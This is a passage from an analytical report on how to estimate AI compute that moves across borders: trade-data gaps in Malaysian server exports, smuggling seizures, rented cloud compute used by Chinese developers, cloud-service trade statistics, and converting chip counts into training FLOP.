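Exporters also had less reason to mislead Malaysian customs in the first 18 of the 24 months than in the last six. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reports that in July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits for American AI chips leaving the country. Before then, exporters had no Malaysian permit to avoid, though they might still have worried about American investigators.

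On balance, the assumption is more plausible for China's figure than for Malaysia's. The gap is reasonable evidence that many servers reached China without appearing in Malaysian data as exports to China, but weaker evidence that all of them were smuggled. The $3.2 billion is a rough figure for investigators to explain, and it could be too high or too low.

### The surge from Taiwan

Other widely cited figures cover only shipments into Malaysia. Taiwan's exports of computers to Malaysia were $3.4 million in March 2023, $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) cites a further rise to $2.74 billion in April, and a total of $6.45 billion for the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024.

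These figures are less precise than they look. TrendForce gives $2.40 billion for March, over half a billion dollars more than Tom's Hardware. TrendForce's headline and Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* both call the goods GPUs, the type of processor that Nvidia sells for AI, but the four-digit heading covers all computers. Even so, AI servers are by far the most likely reason for an increase this large, because Malaysian demand for Taiwanese laptops would not suddenly grow hundreds of times over.

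The surge does not prove that the servers left Malaysia. The country had a data-centre boom, and Teoh reports that data centres accounted for 43.9 percent of the investments the country approved in the first half of 2026, up from 0.4 percent in 2021. Industry sources told Teoh that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Chinese companies could therefore have created much of the demand by renting servers in Malaysia, without moving any to China.

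The timing also has an innocent explanation, since buyers had good reason to stock up before May 15, 2025, when an American rule that would have limited chip sales to Malaysia was due to take effect. Heim mentioned this possibility, along with processing in Malaysia before shipment elsewhere. Taiwan's export records would look the same in all these cases.

Even if two countries' records match perfectly, they may not show where the servers ended up. In a Singapore fraud case, the authorities accused several people of misleading suppliers about who would use servers that went from Singapore to Malaysia. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) reports that investigators were trying to find out whether the servers, made by Dell and Super Micro, had continued to other countries. Singapore's export records and Malaysia's import records could match wherever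 the servers are now.

### Individual shipments and seizures

Shipment-level records can show onward movement directly. Each record covers one consignment and usually lists the companies, the date and the declared value, and sometimes the chip model. For example, All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) identified six shipments of A100 and H100 chips, worth $642,060 in total, bound for two Chinese companies. In two of them, a Vietnamese company sent 8 and then 16 A100s to a company in Hong Kong.

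C4ADS found 50 such shipments from 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. They passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. The average shipment was worth $268,000, about the price of one eight-chip server. In earlier work with the New York Times, C4ADS found a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing servers from Taiwan. Records marked those servers as containing restricted Nvidia chips.

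These cases are far more specific than a mirror gap, because an analyst doesn't have to guess the product from a customs code or assume that a missing export was a restricted one. But they can't be used to estimate a total. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, and says that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. The method also misses exporters who lied to customs about what they were shipping. Even if all $13.4 million had gone through Malaysia in 2024–25, it would be 0.4 percent of the gap that Juniewicz found.

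Some traders give customs false descriptions of AI servers, as two seizures in Malaysia show. On June 5, 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport found 72 servers with advanced AI chips declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). On October 15 they found another 30, also falsely described and without the required permit. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that officials linked the October shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including the one in June.

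| Seizure | Servers | Value | Value per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 72 | RM52.9 million (about $12.9 million) | About $179,000 |
| October 2026 | 30 | RM50 million ($12.2 million) | About $407,000 |

The seizures only partly support the smuggling explanation. They confirm that some exporters give Malaysian customs false information, but the authorities named the destination only as another Asian country. The seizures also happened after the period that Juniewicz studied. Both shipments were passing through the airport's free trade zone, so they might not have appeared in Malaysia's export statistics under any code even if they had got through.

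TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) reports that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, had sent the server to Malaysia before it was found in Shanghai. Some chips sent to Malaysia may also reach Russia. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies Chinese companies that offer restricted Nvidia chips to Russian buyers through warehouses in Hong Kong, and at least one of them says it gets chips from Malaysia.

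Malaysia's government could examine the question with better data than outsiders have, because customs officers can match an importer's declarations with its later exports, while outsiders have to work from published totals and incomplete shipment records. The deputy trade minister says the authorities will determine whether chips that came into or through the country left again, and whether the shipments complied with Malaysian law (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

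### A before-and-after test

Fisman and Wei inferred tax evasion from the fact that the gap was larger where tax rates were higher. A researcher could run a similar test for AI servers by checking whether the gap varies with export controls. The design below is a proposal, and its figures are invented.

The July 2025 permit rule is a natural starting point, because it covered advanced AI chips but not ordinary computer equipment. For each product and month, the analyst would calculate:

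**Gap = log(imports reported by China) − log(exports reported by Malaysia)**

This reverses Fisman and Wei's order, so that a positive gap means missing exports. The analyst would then estimate:

**Gap = product effect + month effect + β × (controlled product, after the rule) + error**

The product effect absorbs any discrepancy that always affects a product, such as a difference in classification. The month effect absorbs anything that changes for all products at once. The coefficient β then measures how much more the gap grew for controlled products than for the others. Each cell in the table shows China's imports divided by Malaysia's exports, in millions of dollars per month.

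| Product | Before the rule | After the rule | Change in the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers (8471.50) | 150 ÷ 50 = 3.0 | 160 ÷ 20 = 8.0 | × 2.67 |
| Laptops and storage drives | 200 ÷ 160 = 1.25 | 240 ÷ 160 = 1.5 | × 1.2 |

The server ratio grew by a factor 2.67 ÷ 1.2, or about 2.2, times that for other equipment, so β is the natural logarithm of 2.2, or about 0.8. The code also includes ordinary servers, so it would be better to use shipment data to separate expensive servers from cheap ones. The analyst should also repeat the calculation with servers and parts combined, because declaring a server as a component moves the gap from one code to another, much like the milling machines in Fisman and Wei's study.

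The analyst would need to write down the predictions in advance, because otherwise a supporter of the smuggling explanation could claim almost any result as confirmation.

| What is really happening | China's server imports | Malaysia's server exports | Server gap relative to other products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling continues, and exporters stop declaring it | Steady | Fall | Widens |
| The permit rule stops the smuggling | Fall | Steady | Narrows |
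| The gap comes from origin rules or routing | No break | No break | Unchanged |

The last row would be evidence against diversion, especially if the gap were as large for cheap servers as for expensive ones. It would not be conclusive, because American rules already gave exporters a reason to hide shipments before July 2025, and the Malaysian permit may have had little effect. If most of the gap disappeared in a comparison of Malaysia's exports to all destinations, that would be stronger evidence against diversion.

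Even if the result is positive, an unrelated change in how either country records servers could have produced the same β, because this test has only one or two controlled codes, while Fisman and Wei had 1,663 products with many different tax rates. One remedy is to run the test on other countries that export servers to China but introduced no permit rule. If the gap for Malaysian servers grew more than the gaps for almost all of those countries, a change in Chinese record-keeping would be an unlikely cause.

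The rush before May 2025 makes that spring a poor baseline, so the "before" period should probably end in February. A second rule change came on November 16, 2026, when, WireScreen reports, the United States began requiring licences for chip shipments to Malaysia and four other countries. A repeat of the test around that date would be harder to interpret, because Nvidia responded by telling its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia and three of its neighbours, according to the Financial Times report that seldon.report's *26 November 2026* (2026) summarises. If the gap shrinks after that date, the reason may be that Malaysia has fewer new servers to export.

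## Estimating computing rented across borders

Customs officers record a server when it crosses a border, not when a new tenant starts using it. If a Chinese developer rents 1,000 servers that are already in Malaysia, no goods move and neither country's customs data change. The developer can send its training data and bring back the finished model over the internet or in hand luggage. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models there and take them home. Even a perfect record of servers entering and leaving Malaysia would not have revealed the trip, so an estimate of rented computing has to start from what tenants use or pay.

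### The use identity

For any company or country:

**Computing used = computing owned + rented from others − rented to others − idle capacity**

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that SpaceX, for example, owned about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026. From May it rented about 280,000 of these, and possibly more, to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, without physically moving any chips. That left about 1.1 million for SpaceX's own AI developer, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), not counting any it rented from others.

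Every rental appears in the identity twice, as an addition for the tenant and a subtraction for the owner. Across the world the two cancel, and use equals ownership minus idle capacity. The tenant's and owner's accounts both record the rental, but companies rarely publish enough detail to match them. CoreWeave disclosed that two unnamed customers brought in 45 and 20 percent of its revenue in early 2026, and Epoch AI infers that they were Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft also rents computing to OpenAI, so an analyst who counted the chips under both tenants might count some twice.

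Idle capacity can be large when purchases are growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025 but had 3.4 million running, because of the delay between delivery and installation. The difference is larger than Epoch AI's estimate of all the computing Anthropic used at the time.

### Epoch AI's estimates for five developers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much computing five American developers used at the end of 2025.

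| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or about 30 percent of the world total of around 20 million. The other 70 percent includes chips awaiting installation, Meta's and Google's advertising systems, and the computing of every other company that uses AI chips, so most of it is not hidden.

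The estimates cover computing for research, training and serving users. They exclude capacity that a parent company rents to outsiders, and they don't show which country the chips are in. "Used" means available to the developer, so a rented chip counts even when it is idle. Epoch AI does not model how busy the chips are, so the last term of the identity is only partly measured.

OpenAI's figure is one of the better estimates because the company disclosed its power capacity, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI checked the power-based estimate by dividing OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing by typical rental prices, which gave 1.64 million H100e. For the end of 2024, however, the spending method gave 506,000 H100e, about a third more than the 384,000 from the power method. Trade statistics contain this kind of spending information, and the two methods differed this much even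 for a single well-documented company.

The evidence for Anthropic is more indirect. Epoch AI relies on an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips, growth late in the year or different accounting could explain the discrepancy. For DeepMind and Meta, the main uncertainty is how the parent company divides its chips. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind used between a third and two-thirds of Google's running capacity, and says this involves "significant guesswork".

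Accounting also affects which chips count as a developer's. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models on their own platforms. Anthropic pays for that computing and books all the revenue, so Epoch AI includes it in Anthropic's total. When Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models, OpenAI didn't pay for the computing and, before 2026, booked only 20 percent of the revenue, so Epoch AI leaves it out of OpenAI's total. Whether this computing is included changes the estimates by around 10 to 25 percent.

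### Chinese developers in foreign data centres

The five developers that Epoch AI covers are all American. Chinese developers have a stronger reason to rent abroad, because American export controls prevent them from buying the best Nvidia chips. OODA Loop's *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* summarises a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asia. Offshore training had increased steadily since April 2025, when the United States restricted sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for China.

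*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) gives chip counts for two rentals, and *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (The Online Citizen, 2026) gives a third, citing the Wall Street Journal. The last column of the table assumes each Blackwell chip, including the B200, equals 2.5 H100e.

| Chinese user | Where or from whom | Reported chips | Approximate H100e |
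|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up | Data centre in Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwell chips | 5,750 |
| Tencent | Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 B200s | 37,500 |
| ByteDance | Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | 90,000 |

Tan considers INF Tech's 2,300 chips enough to adapt a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train one. That may be true of today's largest models, but at the European Commission's assumed rate, the same chips would perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, in about six weeks.

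The owner, host and user of AI chips are often in three different countries. In Johor, Malaysia, the American company Oracle provides computing to ByteDance. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market*, credit this relationship with making Johor the world's second-largest AI hub. Ownership can also be unclear. Grunewald notes that Alibaba reportedly lent money to its supplier Megaspeed and took Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral, which makes it look almost as if Alibaba owned the chips.

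Such rentals were not secret or illegal when these reports appeared. Tan writes that American law allowed them even in data centres inside the United States. Malaysia's trade ministry said in June 2025 that AI servers were not controlled goods under Malaysian law and that data centres could make their own commercial decisions. The American rules changed on November 19, 2026, when a licence requirement took effect for data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

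Estimates of the total vary widely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, gives a median of about 1.03 million H100e for the computing that China can reach remotely, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The estimate combines ranges for known projects with a multiplier for undiscovered ones, and the largest source of uncertainty is ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Johor. The three rentals in the table would make up 13 percent of the median. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use remote chips for large-scale training, because sending data over long distances causes delays. The argument is unconvincing, since the heavy communication in a training run is between chips in the same data centre, and the Financial Times report describes training of this kind.

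King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates an upper limit on Chinese rentals by subtraction. King starts with the roughly 20 million H100e sold since 2022 and removes chips sold to China and to companies that don't rent out computing, which leaves 16 million. Removing what American frontier developers use leaves 11 million, and sorting through smaller owners reduces this to about 9 million. King treats this figure only as an upper limit, since it also includes computing rented by customers outside China, such as hospitals, banks and start-ups. The lower limit, based on reported rentals, is 670,000 H100e, and King thinks the true figure is likely to be close to it if the reports are accurate.

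A second ChinaTalk article estimates China's total computing by adding up the work that Chinese AI companies need to do. Its estimate of 2.8 million H100e is almost the same as the first article's total for owned and rented chips. The agreement is encouraging but doesn't test the figure for rentals, because the first article could have overestimated rented chips and underestimated smuggled or domestic ones by similar amounts.

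### How trade statistics record cloud services

A foreign tenant's payments should appear in the balance of payments, even though no goods cross the border. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes the international rules for these statistics, and its draft *Compilation Guidance for Cloud Computing* places cloud services in the broad category of computer services. In the United States, cloud computing and data storage made up 22 percent of computer services exports in 2024, up from 4 percent in 2006. That 22 percent includes AI chip rental, but no separate figure for it is published.

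Some rentals may not count as services. If a customer has a long-term contract for a dedicated server and bears the operating risk, the new international standards treat the customer as the server's economic owner. The contract is then a financial lease, and statisticians record the payments as loan repayments with interest. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity in contracts of five to seven years. The largest AI rentals could therefore be the most likely to be missing from the services data, depending on who bears the risk.

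Trade statistics may also show the wrong partner country when the company that sends the bill is outside the host country. In an example from the IMF guidance, users in country A pay 100 to a cloud company's headquarters in C, which passes 60 to its data centre in B. Ideally, statisticians would record a purchase of 100 from B and a dividend of 40 from B to C. They usually record the payments as made instead, which the IMF accepts as the most practical method. The guidance also considers billing through a separate centre in a fourth country, D, as some cloud companies do in Luxembourg.

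| Recorded exports of computer services | Ideal method | Following payments | Following payments through D |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (data centre) | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| C (headquarters) | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| D (billing centre) | not involved | not involved | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 160 | 260 |

The same computing can appear in the statistics as exports of 100, 160 or 260. When there is a billing centre, the host records the smallest exports of the three exporters, and its only recorded customer is the headquarters in C.

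Tenants also rent through subsidiaries. If the subsidiary is in a third country, it is recorded as the customer. If a Chinese developer sets up a company in Malaysia to rent servers there, the tenant and the landlord are both Malaysian residents, so the rental does not count as international trade. The only trace in the balance of payments might be the money the parent sent to fund its subsidiary. Companies use both arrangements in the ordinary course of business, without necessarily intending to hide anything.

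Statistical offices know about these problems but lack the data to correct them. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveyed member states about cloud statistics in September 2025. Only about half responded, and they reported significant difficulties with most cross-border transactions. According to the IMF guidance, even providers cannot easily determine where they process a customer's data. That is true of ordinary cloud services, which move work between sites automatically, but less so of a training run that occupies thousands of chips at one site for weeks. The provider would know where the run took place, but no one has to publish the location for the trade statistics.

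### Adapting the profit formula

Tørsløv and colleagues estimated shifted profits by subtracting a normal level of profit, based on wages, from what foreign companies recorded in a haven. An analogous formula for computing would be:

**Excess computing = host capacity − benchmark ratio × domestic demand**

Host capacity is all the AI computing installed in the country. Domestic demand could be measured by residents' annual spending on cloud and AI services, and the benchmark ratio is how much computing comparable countries need per dollar of that spending. This adaptation is a proposal, not a published estimate, and the host country's figures below are invented.

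The excess is not quite the same as foreign use. Residents, foreign tenants and idle chips together account for all the capacity, while residents may meet some of their demand from data centres abroad. If the benchmark measures domestic demand correctly, then:

**Excess computing = foreign use − residents' use of computing abroad + idle capacity**

Suppose the host has 400,000 H100e, its residents spend $2.4 billion a year, and the benchmark is 25,000 H100e per billion dollars.

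| Step | H100e |
|---|---|
| Host capacity | 400,000 |
| Minus domestic demand (2.4 × 25,000) | −60,000 |
| Excess computing | 340,000 |
| Minus idle capacity | −40,000 |
| Plus residents' use of computing abroad | +10,000 |
| Estimated foreign use | 310,000 |
| Minus foreign use that tenants have reported | −260,000 |
| Unreported foreign use | 50,000 |

To find out whose computing this is, the analyst can follow Tørsløv and colleagues and divide foreign use among partners according to their shares of the host's excess service exports. Suppose this method assigns 50 percent of foreign use to P, 40 percent to Q and 10 percent to R. In this example, Q is a billing centre, and tenants report their use by the country of their headquarters.

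| Partner | Allocated by payments | Reported by tenants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 155,000 | 140,000 | 15,000 |
| Q (billing centre) | 124,000 | 10,000 | 114,000 |
| R | 31,000 | 110,000 | −79,000 |
| Total | 310,000 | 260,000 | 50,000 |

R's negative figure shows that something is wrong with the allocation, so Q may not be concealing all of the 114,000 H100e in its row. R's developers have honestly reported 110,000 H100e and pay for most of it through subsidiaries in Q. The total of 50,000 is more meaningful than any of the rows because routing payments through Q doesn't affect it.

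The total for unreported computing still depends heavily on the estimate of domestic demand. If domestic demand were 110,000 H100e instead of 60,000, unreported computing would fall to zero, while the excess would fall only from 340,000 to 290,000. The method can therefore provide strong evidence that a host serves many foreigners without showing whether any of them are unreported. Tørsløv and colleagues had the same problem with their estimate for Belgium.

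The benchmark is also harder to choose than theirs. They compared foreign companies with local ones in the same haven, which held local conditions constant. Data centres have no equivalent local group, because one building often serves both local and foreign tenants, so the benchmark has to come from other countries. Those countries may themselves rent out computing or depend on American data centres. Using a country that meets most of its demand from abroad would make the benchmark too low and every host's estimated excess too high.

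Payments can provide a second estimate that needs no benchmark. If the host earned $4.5 billion a year from renting AI chips to foreigners, those foreigners would be renting about 257,000 H100e at $2.00 per H100e-hour, or about 342,000 at $1.50. These prices are plausible, since Epoch AI uses $1.50 to $2.50 for Anthropic in 2024 and $1.20 to $1.50 for Meta's long contracts in 2025. The range of 257,000 to 342,000 includes the first estimate of 310,000, but subtracting the reported 260,000 leaves anywhere from slightly less than zero to 82,000 H100e unreported. The analyst would also have to separate the $4.5 billion from payments for other computer services.

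### Electricity instead of wages

Electricity use seems a natural replacement for wages when estimating computing in data centres. Wages are not much use because data centres employ few people for the amount of computing they do, whereas chips draw power where they run, regardless of who rents them or where the bill is sent.

But the formula doesn't work if electricity replaces wages, because foreign tenants' chips use as much power as local tenants' chips. If the invented host's data centres draw 423 megawatts and the benchmark is 945 H100e per megawatt, the expected capacity is 400,000 H100e, which is exactly what is installed. The excess is zero, and would be whether foreigners rented all of the chips or none. The formula worked with wages because they stayed in place when profits moved, but electricity is used wherever the computing happens.

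Electricity is more useful for checking the first term, host capacity. If power use implied 400,000 H100e but owners reported only 300,000, the missing 100,000 would need explaining. The conversion from power to H100e depends heavily on the type of chip. The table uses Epoch AI's figures, including those in its *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* for a Chinese data centre that probably uses Huawei chips.

| Chips | H100e per megawatt | Capacity implied by 423 megawatts |
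|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 557 | 236,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 688 | 291,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 754 | 319,000 |
| Nvidia, mix of generations | 945 | 400,000 |
| Google TPUs, mix of generations | 1,009 | 427,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1,211 | 512,000 |

These figures cover only the computing equipment's power. Electricity companies also meter cooling and other losses, and Epoch AI allows for total consumption of 1.1 to 1.7 times the equipment's power. If the 423 megawatts were the metered total, the equipment would draw between 249 and 385 megawatts, and the Nvidia mix would imply 235,000 to 364,000 H100e. An analyst who knew neither which chips were in use nor how large the cooling losses were could hardly detect a discrepancy of 50,000 H100e.

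Electricity used outside data centres would be a closer equivalent to wages, because it roughly indicates the size of the domestic economy and does not rise when a foreign developer rents more chips. But an aluminium smelter uses so much electricity that it would make a country appear to need far more AI than it does. Spending on digital services is probably a better indicator, despite its gaps.

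### Cheap power, land and legitimate exports

Tørsløv and colleagues found no sign that havens were unusually good places to do business, but some countries are better places for data centres. Developers want cheap and reliable power, available land, quick permits and good network connections, and a country with all of these will host far more computing than its residents need. The formula would flag it as a haven even if every tenant had reported all their computing. Countries with abundant hydropower export aluminium for similar reasons, and those exports aren't treated as evidence of evasion.

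Malaysia's data-centre growth is as consistent with ordinary cloud business as with suspicious activity. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the country had been on track to become the world's third-largest for data centres by 2026. McKinsey's *Beyond the spillover* attributes 70 percent of the largest cloud companies' demand in East and Southeast Asia, excluding mainland China, to Western providers and 30 percent to Chinese ones. A large excess in Malaysia would therefore partly reflect Amazon, Google and Microsoft serving their regional customers.

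An analyst could adjust the benchmark for electricity prices, land costs and network connections, and treat only the remaining excess as unusual. This would help, but it could also remove some unreported computing from the excess, because a developer that wants to avoid attention also wants cheap power and may choose the same places as everyone else.

A comparison over time would be more informative, as it was in Fisman and Wei's study of tariffs. If Chinese tenants' share of Malaysian capacity rose sharply after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, export controls would be the likely cause, because Malaysian land and power did not suddenly become cheaper then. But the rise would not be evidence of concealment, since the rentals were legal and some tenants may have reported them.

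### Research and models booked elsewhere

A finished AI model is intellectual property, which a company can transfer to another subsidiary by signing a contract. According to the IMF guidance, profit shifting through such property seems to have a notable effect on cloud services. Ireland and the Netherlands accounted for 2 percent of OECD GDP in 2016 but 53 percent of OECD computer services exports. An estimate of data centre locations based on those exports would have placed far too many in the two countries.

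Suppose a developer in P trains a model on rented servers in the invented host, and its contract makes up 20 percent of the host's excess service exports. For tax reasons, it transfers the model and the rental contract to its subsidiary in Q, while the same researchers keep running the same job on the same chips. P's share of the payments falls from 50 to 30 percent, and Q's rises from 40 to 60 percent. This moves 62,000 H100e from P to Q in the allocation, which is more than all the unreported computing in the example.

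Companies can also report research costs in an unexpected part of their accounts. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports most of its shared AI research under "Alphabet-level activities", which cost $16.8 billion in 2025 and also include some legal, personnel and philanthropic expenses. An analyst who looked for DeepMind's research in Google Cloud's accounts would miss it. The $16.8 billion total doesn't show how much was spent on computing, and Epoch AI treats it as only weak evidence of how much computing DeepMind uses.

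Computing can also move without changing the trade statistics. For example, a company that owns data centres in two countries can move a training job from one to the other without any payment between them. Before interpreting a sudden change in service payments as a change in computing, an analyst should check whether the host's server imports or electricity use also changed. If neither did, the likely explanation is a new contract or a new owner on paper, although a new tenant could also have taken over chips that were already running.

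## From installed chips to training runs

An analyst who knew how many chips a developer was renting would still have to work out what those chips could train. The European Commission's formula makes the conversion:

**Training FLOP = chips × rated speed × utilisation × time**

At 40 percent utilisation, an H100 performs about 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day with 16-bit numbers, a common precision for training. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws, therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days, for example 29,000 H100s for 100 days. That many H100s would supply less than 2 percent of the computing that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

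The table shows how many chips would finish the same run in 100 days. It uses the A100's rated 16-bit speed of 312 trillion operations per second, slightly above the 300 trillion in the Commission's guidelines. It uses Epoch AI's conversion factors for Amazon's Trainium2 (0.66 H100e) and Nvidia's GB200 (2.53 H100e). These factors come from 8-bit speeds and are assumed to hold at 16 bits too.

| Chip | 25% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
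|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 148,000 | 93,000 | 74,000 |
| Trainium2 | 71,000 | 45,000 | 36,000 |
| H100 | 47,000 | 29,000 | 23,000 |
| GB200 | 19,000 | 12,000 | 9,000 |

Numerical precision matters as much as utilisation. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer that trained at 8 bits and kept utilisation at 40 percent would need only about 1.5 million chip-days.

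Outsiders usually have to guess the utilisation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 percent for the main training of Chinese models on H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s but slower memory and connections. They assume less for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from the better ones, because generating text uses the chips less efficiently. Their range for reinforcement learning differs between the main text (5 to 20 percent) and the appendix (1 to 10 percent).

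Breakdowns also slow training runs. According to Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, an H100 fails about once every 50,000 hours, so in a run on 29,000 of them, one would fail about every 100 minutes. Each time, the developer loses the work done since it last saved the model, and then has to replace or restart the hardware.

The uncertainty is large even for a well-studied run. Based partly on satellite images of the data centre, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Multiplying the two lowest values gives 3.6 million chip-days, and multiplying the two highest gives 16.5 million. At 40 percent utilisation, that is 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

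### How developers divide their computing

At any given time, most of a developer's chips are not training its next model. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists the main uses as training (in several stages), evaluation, experiments, the company's own use of its models, and service to customers. It suggests that companies probably track these uses in detail because they have to plan large runs months ahead, but that public estimates based on spending cannot show that detail.

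Most available estimates separate either research and development (R&D) from serving users, or final training runs from other R&D. A final run produces the released model and includes its reinforcement learning.

| Developer | Quantity | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | R&D out of all computing | About 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | R&D out of all computing spending | About 60% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Final runs out of R&D spending | 9.6% |
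| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | Final runs out of R&D spending | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | Final runs out of R&D spending | 22.6% |

The first row is from Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates. The second is from Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending. That breakdown relies on press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models, and it implies that the company spent another $2.7 billion on serving them. The other three rows are Denain and Wu's best estimates. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

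Denain and Wu estimate the cost of a final run by dividing its FLOP by the operations a chip performs in an hour, then multiplying by an hourly rental price of $1.50 to $3.00. A run of 10^26 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation would cost $105 million to $211 million by the same method. They compare each company's spending with the models it released about a quarter later, because developers pay for computing months before a release.

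These percentages depend on uncertain estimates. For OpenAI, the reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, the latter being one year's portion of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for research in 2024. If it had assumed three, the share of final runs would fall from 9.6 to about 8 percent. For MiniMax, about 40 percent of the estimated training cost comes from a single model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent.

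The shares also measure spending, and experiments probably get fewer operations per dollar than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Final runs are therefore likely to account for a somewhat larger share of FLOP than of spending. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), which measured one project's computing directly, found that training the final versions of Moshi, a speech model, took less than 4 percent of the total, while design and tuning took 71 percent. Moshi was a small project compared with a frontier model, but it is further evidence that experiments can use far more computing than the final run.

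Data generation is the least documented use of AI computing. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario published in 2025, projected that in 2027 a leading company would use 20 percent of its computing to generate training data and 35 percent for experiments. These figures are guesses, too uncertain to subtract from a company's chip count.

### What is left for training

The accounting identity for a single developer is:

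**Computing for main training = total − serving users − experiments − data generation − reinforcement learning − idle capacity**

The table works through an example for a hypothetical developer that uses as much computing for R&D as for serving users, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025. Its final training runs, including reinforcement learning, take 18 percent of its R&D computing.

| Use over one year | H100e |
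|---|---|
| Total | 100,000 |
| Serving users | −45,000 |
| Experiments and failed runs | −30,000 |
| Idle capacity | −10,000 |
| Data generation | −7,000 |
| Reinforcement learning for the final model | −3,000 |
| Left for main training | 5,000 |

At 40 percent utilisation, 5,000 H100s working all year on one model would perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. If serving users took 40,000 H100e rather than the estimated 45,000, a difference of 11 percent, the amount left for training would double and the run would exceed 10^26 FLOP. If serving took 50,000, nothing would be left for training. Epoch AI's 90 percent ranges for developers' total computing are already wider than this, and dividing the total by purpose adds more uncertainty.

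In this example, reinforcement learning uses three of every eight chips assigned to the final model but, at 10 percent utilisation, contributes only about an eighth of the model's FLOP. A picture of how a developer trains its models can therefore differ considerably depending on whether it is based on chips or FLOP.

Multiplying total capacity by estimated shares is safer than subtracting, because the error is proportional to the shares and can't wipe out the whole estimate. If R&D used half of OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025, it had about 870,000 H100e, and 9.6 percent of that is about 84,000 H100e for final runs, enough for 10^26 FLOP in five weeks. But the shares change over time. R&D took about 74 percent of OpenAI's computing spending in 2024, and an analyst who still used that figure would get 123,000 H100e for final runs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion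 in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, but estimating training compute from that total requires the same uncertain shares.

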